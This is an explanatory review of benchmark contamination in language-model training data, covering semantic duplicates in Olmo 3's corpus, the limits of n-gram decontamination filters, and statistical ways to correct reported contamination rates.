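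A semantic duplicate can contain a wrong answer. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. The matching training text restates the problem and answers it with a faulty program, which reports that Alice can't eat any cakes when there is only one. An MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short C function that uses integer division to compute 4/3, gets 1, and so returns a volume that is a quarter too small. Training on these texts would make a model familiar with the tasks but also teach it the mistakes.

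### What published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the decontamination methods from published model releases on the duplicates they had found. On CodeForces, the best single method removed 6.5 percent of them, and all the methods combined removed 10.9 percent. On MBPP, all the methods combined removed 0.6 percent.

These figures understate what string matching can do, because the Olmo 3 team had already filtered its data. Suppose a corpus contains 100 duplicates, and a first string-matching filter removes 60 close copies. If a second one finds 4 of the remaining 40, its recall is 10 percent, even though the two filters together have found 64 of the original 100. To the extent that the Olmo 3 team's search covered these two benchmarks, the new test measures what other filters would add to it.

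The definition of a duplicate matters even more. A language model sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs into seven types. The sample consisted of all 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs, with at most five per MBPP task. The examples adapt the baker problem.

| Type of duplicate | Example | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | "sold" for "sells" | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | "Each box at a bakery holds 12 rolls" | 9.9% | 19.3% |
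| In another programming language | – | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another natural language | A French translation | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem | How many rolls did she sell? | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | The same question for any number of rolls and boxes | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same method, different problem | The rows of chairs | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four types pose the same problem as the test item, and they make up 27 percent of the pairs on CodeForces. If the filters removed only pairs of these types, they found 40 percent of them. About four fifths of the pairs they missed were different problems, which string searches aren't meant to find. So most of the filters' apparent failure on CodeForces comes from the broad definition of a duplicate.

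On MBPP, string matching fails under either definition. The first four types make up 30 percent of the pairs, and the filters found at most 2 percent of those. MBPP's tasks are very short. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has 10 words, too few for a single 13-word window, and the C function that duplicates it has no description. A filter could also compare the solutions, but programmers can write the same function in many ways. These estimates are rough because the MBPP pairs are a sample and the filters may have removed some pairs of the other three types.

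### Exact copies of ZebraLogic

A ZebraLogic puzzle gives clues about several people or houses, and the solver must work out which attributes belong to each. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten most similar training texts for every puzzle in the benchmark. At least 49.5 percent of the puzzles had an exact copy, with its solution, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. The share was at least 70 percent for puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. The paper sometimes gives 70 percent as the figure for the whole benchmark, but its count supports only the 49.5 percent figure.

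An n-gram search can find exact copies like these, so either nobody compared this dataset with this benchmark or the comparison went wrong. The Olmo 3 team's check with random rewards could not have revealed the problem, because it tested the base model and the copies entered at a later stage.

The Olmo 3 team evaluated its model on ZebraLogic. The model scored 18 percent after training on example responses, 28.4 percent after training on pairs of answers and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the pairs of answers, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning. They think the second increase, of 4.5 points, probably came from training on the test puzzles. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning on other problems might also have raised the score. Comparing scores on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size, before and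 after reinforcement learning, would help separate the two effects.

The researchers could find the copies only because the data is public. They warn that concluding Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated would be unfair and would discourage other developers from publishing their data.

### Training on duplicates

Besides fine-tuning Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies of half a benchmark, as described earlier, the researchers fine-tuned it on semantic duplicates and again tested it on both halves. They made the duplicates in a different way for each of three benchmarks:

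- For MuSR, a model wrote new stories from the original facts, or from facts altered in ways that leave the culprit the same.
- For ZebraLogic, the researchers reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes.
- For MBPP, a model reworded the tasks and wrote new Python solutions, which had to pass the original tests.

Each benchmark also had a control, a related benchmark on which scores should improve if the model has learned a more general skill. The controls were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

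| Benchmark | Training data | Trained half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, shuffled and with new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
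| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on semantic duplicates helped as much as training on exact copies. On ZebraLogic, rewording the puzzles removed nearly all of the benefit, and the most heavily altered versions made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied tasks, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves of the benchmark.

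Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when a model improves on unseen items from a benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Their evidence that the improvement doesn't carry over to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so the test may be too hard for it to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The improvement did carry over to HumanEval, the control most similar to its paired benchmark, where the score rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and that a flat score is only weak evidence against a more general improvement.

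The MuSR result may also have little to do with duplicates. The held-out half improved as much as the trained half, so hardly any of the gain can come from having seen particular items. Any 125 murder mysteries with good solutions might have worked as well. Training the model on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's data changed its score by less than 3 points, but those texts aren't murder mysteries. A better comparison would use new mysteries from MuSR's generator.

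The quality of the solutions mattered too. In a shorter run on exact copies, Olmo 3 reached 87.1 percent with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5 percent with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which is less accurate on MuSR. Olmo 3 probably learned, in part, how a stronger model reasons about this kind of story.

### The natural-rate experiment

Half a benchmark is a large amount of contamination, so the researchers also tested an amount based on the rate they had found in Olmo 3's data. For MBPP, 40 percent of the texts in the top 0.1 percent by similarity were semantic duplicates. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training texts.

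They applied this rate to MuSR. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. In the contaminated version, 500 of these gave way to semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. A third version had four exact copies of each item instead. The researchers trained three base models on each set for ten epochs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

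| Model | Half of MuSR | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Held-out | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Held-out | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Held-out | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

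Training on the semantic duplicates raised accuracy on held-out items by 10 to 11 points over clean training in all three models. The evidence is stronger for the Qwen models, where the difference was already significant after five epochs. Olmo 3 showed no benefit at that point, and part of its later advantage came from a decline in the clean Olmo 3 model, whose accuracy on these items fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth epochs.

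Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score 50 percent, and all three models started close to that. The duplicates may have taught them how to approach this kind of question. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* attributes the gains in its experiments to memorisation instead. But its models were far smaller, with at most 344 million parameters, and saw only exact copies, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

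The dose probably shouldn't be called natural. MuSR has no known semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and the rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are common beginners' exercises. The rate seems high even for MBPP, because if each training text duplicated only one task, the duplicates of 257 tasks would make up a tenth of all training texts.

Elsewhere, the paper reports "tens to one hundred" duplicates per item for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with this rate. The researchers compared each test item with about 350 million texts, so a rate of 4 in 10,000 implies 140,000 duplicates per item. The smaller figure may include only the pairs confirmed by the judge, which was given only a small sample of the candidates. If the smaller figure is the true total, the natural rate is more than a thousand times lower than the one in the experiment.

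Because all 125 items were duplicated at once, MuSR mysteries also made up 5 percent of the training examples. Over ten epochs, the model was trained on 40 duplicates of each item. The experiment shows that a modest share of benchmark-like problems in fine-tuning data can raise scores on held-out items. It is much weaker evidence that the duplicates in an ordinary corpus have an effect this large.

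### Contamination or practice

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that semantic duplicates bias benchmark scores regardless of where the duplicates come from. Training corpora have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, so newer models have probably seen more problems that resemble the test items. Some of their apparent progress in reasoning could come from this broader coverage. The researchers say this makes the gains harder to interpret, but they do not claim the gains are illusory.

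Keeping a benchmark private doesn't fully solve the problem. In his funding proposal for the project, *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, Leech argues that short private questions probably also have counterparts in the training data. One of his examples is "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", which has the same answer as a request to name the artist behind La Gioconda.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, also favour a broad definition, which covers any related information a model has seen that could point it to the correct answer. In their test, copies of a model delete parts of a question, rewrite it and add noise, and the model then answers from the damaged versions. Several models scored higher on these versions than on a faithful copy of the question, which the researchers take as a sign that the fragments triggered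 memories of the benchmark. But they used only 100 questions, so a score of about 70 percent has a standard error of almost 5 points. The rewriting may also have made some questions clearer.

Other developers define contamination more narrowly. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes compact models for devices such as robots, counts a training sample as contaminated only if it matches a test item in both meaning and what it asks for. It explicitly excludes related examples that were "independently constructed". *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) limits semantic contamination to paraphrases and equivalent rewritings. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is in between. Its judge can label a shared method as contamination, but the pipeline removes the sample only if the unfair advantage is severe.

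The case for defining duplicates narrowly is that learning from similar problems is ordinary learning. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. A programmer who can solve the second problem can solve the first by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and seeing that connection is part of the skill a programming test should measure.

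A broad definition is also hard to apply consistently. One CodeForces problem asks the solver to colour numbers so that two numbers have different colours if combining their binary digits with the XOR operation gives a prime. In the matching training text, the condition is instead that their difference is prime. Colouring each number by its remainder after division by 4 solves both problems, because no prime is divisible by 4. The judge labelled this pair "related", which does not count as a duplicate, but it did count the pair about 0s and 1s as a duplicate.

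Removing every text that shares a method with a test item would be impractical for a benchmark like MBPP. Its tasks include sorting a dictionary, flattening a list and reversing the vowels in a word, so a developer would have to remove much of what programming courses teach, and would end up testing a model that few people would want to use.

In response to this objection, Spiesberger and colleagues grant that developers may want to cover every common task in the training data, and that a model can be useful even if it generalises only to similar problems. But they argue that developers should then say openly that they are no longer testing on unfamiliar problems. They add that covering known tasks well may not be the same as being able to handle new ones.

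As with the problems about Emil's and Diane's ages, the harm done by semantic duplicates depends largely on the benchmark's purpose. Semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks do little harm if the score is meant to predict how well a model will write everyday functions, because users' requests have duplicates in the training data too. They matter much more if the score is meant to show that a model can do original research. In either case, a shared algorithm is weak evidence of a leak, since many people write similar exercises independently, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge.

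Both definitions cover texts derived from the test items. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a report on the model Soofi S, discloses such a case. A program selected training questions by label and included GPQA's test questions because they were labeled "train". Reworded versions of these questions then entered the training data, mixed with a large amount of other text. The developers tracked the model's benchmark scores throughout this stage, but the GPQA score rose slowly rather than jumping suddenly, as it would have if the model had really been improving.

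Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a small, openly available model to detect semantic duplicates. They trained two prototypes on the judge's labels, one for each programming benchmark. The MBPP version found 89 percent of the duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other texts. At the same error rates, about 95 percent of its flags would be false in a corpus with 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts. If an embedding search first narrowed the corpus to candidates of which 40 percent are duplicates, only about 1 percent of the flags would be false. But that requires embedding the whole corpus, which at the speed of the original search would take about 200 days on eight H100 chips, or two days on 800. The prototypes also learned the judge's broad definition of a duplicate, so a developer who wanted to remove only reworded test items would have to retrain them with different labels.

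## How far a reported contamination rate can be trusted

Two recent audits looked for exact copies of MMLU questions in DCLM, a corpus of filtered web text. Xu and colleagues found that 27.7 percent of the questions they checked had leaked, while *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports matches for 0.64 percent. Both figures could be correct, because the audits searched different amounts of text and used different rules for what counts as a match.

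Gaps like this partly support critics who say that exact matching gives unreliable counts, though some gaps have simple explanations. A developer who knew how often a search misses leaked items and how often it flags clean ones could correct the count for both errors.

### The rule and its settings

Jiang and colleagues applied several published rules to 1.95 million documents from The Pile. They counted a document as contaminated if any of its sentences was. The table gives some of the results for MMLU, SQuAD and the news summarisation benchmark CNN/Daily Mail.

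| Benchmark | Rule | n | Threshold | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 9 | – | 3.48% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 10 | – | 1.32% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Any shared n-gram | 11 | – | 0.54% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | PaLM | 8 | 70% | 0.03% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 2 | 14 | 70% | 14.71% |
| SQuAD | PaLM | 5 | 50% | 0.078% |
| SQuAD | PaLM | 5 | 70% | 0.008% |
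| MMLU | Llama 2 | 12 | 80% | 6.76% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 24 | 90% | 0.61% |

With the simplest rule, raising n by one removes about 60 percent of the matches. For CNN/Daily Mail, the highest figure is almost 500 times the lowest.

Part of that range comes from using a rule for something it wasn't designed for. PaLM's developers used it to measure how much of a test item occurs in the corpus. Jiang and colleagues applied it in reverse, measuring how much of a training sentence occurs in the benchmark, and few sentences reach 70 percent unless someone copied them. The rule flagged so little text that Jiang and colleagues left it out of their training experiments.

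The Llama 2 figure for CNN/Daily Mail is odd. A document that shares a run of 14 units with the benchmark also shares a run of 9, so the simplest rule at n = 9 should flag at least as many documents as the Llama 2 rule at n = 14, but it flagged less than a quarter as many. One rule may count words and the other tokens, or the Llama 2 rule may have allowed mismatches, but Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

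The threshold alone can decide whether a benchmark looks clean. Xu and colleagues score each item by the share of its 50-character strings that appear in the corpus. They call an item dirty if it scores 80 percent or more and suspicious if it scores between 20 and 80 percent, and their contamination rate is the share of dirty items. Of 1,000 HellaSwag items checked against DCLM, none were dirty but 341 were suspicious, so the rate is 0 percent at their threshold and 34 percent at a threshold of 20 percent. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the rates in a web crawl from January 2025 are 0 and 21 percent at the same two thresholds.

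Repeating a scan under several matching rules shows how much the choice of rule matters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* did this with variants of the rules used for GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 2 and one other project. Its main rates come from a GPT-3-style search for any shared 13-word n-gram.

### Training without the flagged text

If a rule finds real leaks, removing the text it flags should lower a model's scores. Jiang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-small (124 million parameters). They trained it on 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile, then trained new copies, each without the documents that one of the rules had flagged. The filters typically removed between 3 and just over 20 percent of the tokens. The scores showed no consistent pattern, and some hardly changed even when a filter removed more than 30 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that many of the flagged documents were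 not really contaminated.

That is almost certainly true, since leaked test items can't make up 30 percent of The Pile. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether the filters also caught real leaks, because the model was too weak to gain much from them. In a separate run, the researchers added every test item and its answer to the training data once. The model's MMLU score rose from 22.9 to 23.1 percent, still below the 25 percent that guessing would give. Its SQuAD score, which measures how many words of the answer are right, rose from 9.1 to 11.5 out of 100. If leaking all of MMLU adds only about 0.2 points, removing a partial leak can't visibly lower the score.

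Comparing scores on clean and dirty items can also understate the effect of a leak. Every SQuAD question had leaked into the training data of the deliberately contaminated model, but when Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions by their overlap with that data, following Meta's method for Llama 2, some were still labelled "clean". The model scored 9.9 on those questions and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones, so the comparison made the leak appear to have little effect.

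This is a harsh test of Meta's method, though. To get groups similar in size to Meta's, the researchers set the limit for clean items at 70 percent of tokens matched instead of 20. Their clean items had 67 percent of tokens matched on average, so hardly any would have counted as clean under Meta's own threshold.

### Two audits of the same corpus

Xu and colleagues checked up to 1,000 items from each of 24 benchmarks against The Pile, DCLM and two monthly web crawls from 2025. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for nine of the benchmarks. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and AIME 2024 contains the 2024 questions from an American mathematics competition.

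| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
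| HellaSwag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates vary greatly between corpora, even under the same matching rule. SQuAD's rate is 2.7 percent in one month's crawl and 33 percent in the next. Some of the percentages are also based on very few items. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 10 percent is three questions.

For DCLM, several of these rates are far higher than those in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*:

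| Benchmark | At least 80% of 50-character strings, whole corpus | Any 13-word n-gram, sample of documents |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.6% | 0.08% |
| MMLU | 27.7% | 0.64% |
| OpenBookQA | 15.6% | 0.00% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.0% | 0.00% |
| HellaSwag | 0.00% | 0.11% |

The second rule is looser for most items, since a single shared n-gram is enough, and on HellaSwag it does find more. Its low rates elsewhere probably come mainly from the amount of text. Xu and colleagues searched all 17 terabytes of their version of DCLM. The other audit took a sample of up to a million documents, and the DCLM collection that its authors used for training has 630 million. If a test item appears in k of those documents, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

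1 − (1 − 1/630)ᵏ,

or 0.16 percent for one copy, 1.6 percent for 10 and 15 percent for 100. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the share of documents that match a benchmark, but it greatly underestimates the share of items that have leaked.

The audits also compared different text. Xu and colleagues usually used only the question, and only from the test set, while the other audit included the answer options and every split of each benchmark.

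*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* uses its low contamination rates to argue that contamination probably doesn't explain why models score higher after training on corpora with benchmark-like vocabulary. The sampling problem weakens this argument. The paper's retraining experiment is better evidence, since it searched all 630 million documents and removed the matches before retraining the models.

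### Documents, items and passages

A search can match a tiny share of the corpus but a much larger share of the benchmark. *FLUX* flagged 243 of the roughly 62 million documents it searched, or 0.0004 percent, and calls this rate negligible. But those documents matched 517 test items. For MMLU, 117 documents matched 322 items. If these items all came from MMLU's 14,042 test questions, 0.0002 percent of the documents matched 2.3 percent of the benchmark.

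The gap arises because one document can contain many items. In *FLUX*, nine documents matched 34 items from CommonsenseQA. A page with a full set of AIME questions would leak the whole benchmark but count as only one document in 62 million.

The difference can also go in the other direction, as with the many MixtureVitae documents that matched HumanEval's 164 problems. A developer needs the share of documents to know how much text a filter will remove, but the share of items matters more for judging a benchmark score.

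Neither share accounts for the number of copies of each item. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test data in their training corpus, scores on three benchmarks rose at first, then began to fall at around 10 copies. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than with none. The researchers warn that the turning point may depend on the size of the model and the corpus.

How far a contamination rate can be trusted also depends on which part of each test item the search compares. The abstract of Xu and colleagues' paper gives SQuAD's 40 percent as its example of heavy contamination, but for reading benchmarks they searched for the passage, which the model sees during the test anyway, and not the question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, has the highest rate in the other audit, 11.25 percent in an educational web corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* points out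 that a match with the passage can't reveal whether the answer is yes or no.

### Sources that nobody searches

A developer can also report a low rate because the search left out the data that contained the leak. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how this happened when they trained models to reason in Greek. One of their tests had 450 problems from a Greek translation of ProofWriter, a dataset of deduction problems. Their script compared their other sources with the training data. It skipped ProofWriter because they assumed they were using it only for evaluation, but part of the training data had come from the same pool.

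The search found that 175 of the 450 problems (38.9 percent) shared a 13-gram with the training data. It found no matches for the mathematics and commonsense tests. The 450 were hard problems selected from a pool of 1,326, of which 782 (59 percent) had a match. The rate therefore differed by 20 points between the selection and the full pool, although the matching rule and the source of the problems were the same.

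Removing the matching problems changed the models' logic scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos take this variation to mean that some models had memorised more than others. This is plausible for the largest changes, but with only 275 problems left, the smallest could easily be due to chance. Some of the matches may also be false alarms, because a program generated ProofWriter's problems from a limited set of sentence patterns, so two different problems can share 13 words.

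One test in the same study was unfair even though it had no matches. Humans had translated 250 of its mathematics problems, and a commercial model had translated another 1,095. Models from the same family as the commercial model had written many of the training examples. The base model scored 95.6 percent on the human translations and 90.7 percent on the machine translations, whereas three fine-tuned models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training had adapted these models to the commercial model's style. No search for leaked items would find this, because the problems themselves were new to the models.

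### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Suppose that a share r of a benchmark's items has leaked. The search flags a share s of the leaked items, which is its recall, and a share f of the clean ones, which is its false-positive rate. The flagged share of the whole benchmark is then

q = r s + (1 − r) f.

Solving for r gives the true rate:

r = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if the search flags leaked items more often than clean ones (s > f). The table gives the true rate when a search flags 5 percent of the items.

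| False-positive rate | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.4 | Recall 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 44.4% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the search wrongly flags 1 percent of clean items, a reported rate of 5 percent means that about 10 percent of the items have leaked when the search finds 40 percent of leaked items, and about 44 percent when it finds only 10 percent of them. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of clean items, it would report the same rate for a benchmark with no leaks.

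Low recall also magnifies chance variation. If 5 percent of a 1,000-item benchmark is flagged, the standard error of that share is 0.7 percentage points. The correction divides this standard error by s − f, the recall minus the false-positive rate. When f is 1 percent, the standard error of the estimated true rate is 1.8 points at a recall of 0.4 and 7.7 points at a recall of 0.1.

The earlier formula, which uses precision, gives the same result, but precision changes with the share of the benchmark that has leaked. With a recall of 0.4 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, precision is 82 percent if a tenth of the benchmark has leaked and 29 percent if a hundredth has. A precision measured on one benchmark therefore may not apply to another, even if the search has the same error rates on both.

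### Measuring false alarms with new benchmarks

A benchmark can't have leaked into a corpus that is older than its questions, so any match between the two is a false alarm. Xu and colleagues' audit includes several such pairs, although they don't use them to estimate false positives. Their version of DCLM ends in 2022, while GPQA dates from 2023 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, from 2025. They checked 1,329 questions from these two benchmarks against DCLM and found none dirty, so the false-positive rate for questions like these is very probably below 0.3 percent.

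At a threshold of 20 percent, 11 of the 1,329 questions (0.8 percent) count as matches. So do 4 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 (13 percent), probably because AIME questions often end with the same instructions about the form of the answer. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to the threshold and kind of question used to measure it.

A new benchmark can still be contaminated if its questions are old. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, but 16.2 percent of its items were dirty in DCLM because it reuses questions from MMLU.

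### Why recall is seldom known

Developers can estimate recall by altering test items themselves and counting how many the search still recognises, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.5, but the result depends on the alterations they choose. Suppose a search finds every verbatim copy, half of the lightly edited ones and no reworded ones. If those three kinds make up 80, 10 and 10 percent of the leaks, recall is

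0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85.

If the three kinds of leak make up 20, 20 and 60 percent, the figure is 0.30. To tell which figure applies, the developer would need to know what kinds of leak the corpus contains. The developer can't learn this from the search, because it finds some kinds and not others.

A second search could help estimate how many leaked items the first one missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. If one search finds 60 leaked items, another finds 50, and 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. This assumes that the items found by the first search are no easier for the second to find than the rest. But most methods find verbatim copies more easily than reworded translations, so the two searches would tend to find the same items and the estimate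 would usually be too low.

Tests of the model itself don't provide a reliable second count either. *Excess Separability* notes that one common kind, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text, performs close to chance when the texts the model was and wasn't trained on are otherwise alike. The paper's own method, which looks for traces of contamination in a model's internal activity, found none even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. For most released models, outsiders can't search the training corpus at all.

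### When a count is a lower bound

It is tempting to treat the count from an exact search as a minimum, because the search misses edited and reworded items. This is correct only if the missed leaks are at least as numerous as the false alarms:

r (1 − s) ≥ (1 − r) f.

If a leak means that the training data contains a question with its answer, GPT-3's rule probably fails this condition on the reading benchmarks where it mostly matched source passages.

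A safer minimum for the contamination rate is the share of test items that leaked and that the search found. This equals the flagged share multiplied by precision, the fraction of flagged items that are real leaks. Calculating it doesn't require knowing recall, and anyone can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged items. If all 50 items in a sample are real leaks, precision is at least 94 percent with 95 percent confidence.

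Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classify every dirty item. They gave it a matching passage for each item, with 400 characters of text on either side.

| What the passage contained | The Pile | DCLM | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without its answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
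| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The unrelated matches came from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" from CommonsenseQA, which matched a page of unconnected sentences. Such matches are rare, so at least 27 percent of the MMLU questions in the sample appear to have leaked into DCLM, if the model judged correctly and MMLU is typical. If only questions found with their answers count, the minimum is about 23 percent. This figure could be too low, because an answer more than 400 characters from the question would count as missing.

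Whether a match includes the correct answer matters a lot for GSM8K. Most of its matches in the January crawl come from a dataset that tests whether models can spot mistakes. The dataset pairs GSM8K questions with faulty solutions and wrong final answers, so a model that memorised it would do worse on the benchmark.

These minimums apply to a corpus, not to any particular model. Xu and colleagues consider their rates a strong signal that many recent scores overestimate what models can do. But a developer may use only part of a crawl, or remove matches before training, and the model will then have seen fewer of the leaked items. A model can also complete a text that shares no n-gram with its training data, so a count doesn't limit what the model can reproduce.

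### The case for exact counts

Despite these problems, an exact search is often the best place to start. It takes far less compute than an embedding search, so developers can repeat it whenever they add a source or a benchmark.

N-gram matching is also reproducible, because the same program and settings always give the same count for the same texts, whereas a model judge may change its verdict from one run to the next. This advantage disappears if a report omits the unit that n counts, the normalisation, the threshold or the amount of text searched. *Excess Separability* points out that even two well-known studies, OpenAI's of GPT-3 and one of the web corpus C4, aren't directly comparable because they used different n-gram lengths and normalisation. Reported rates can also be inconsistent within a single paper. Xu and colleagues give GSM8K's rate in the January crawl as 5.5 percent in their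 main results, but as 76 of 1,000 items (7.6 percent) in their detailed counts. Two random samples of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would rarely differ by that much.

Anyone can inspect an exact match, because it comes with a document and a passage. Xu and colleagues used such matches to trace how the items had reached the web. AIME questions were on a website that publishes past competitions, and a blog post had quoted a GPQA question as an example. These details help developers decide what to remove and help readers judge whether a match gave the model an advantage.

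An exact search is usually enough to find verbatim leaks if it covers the right data. It found the Greek logic problems once Kirouane and Petrocheilos included the source they had skipped, and it could have found the exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data.
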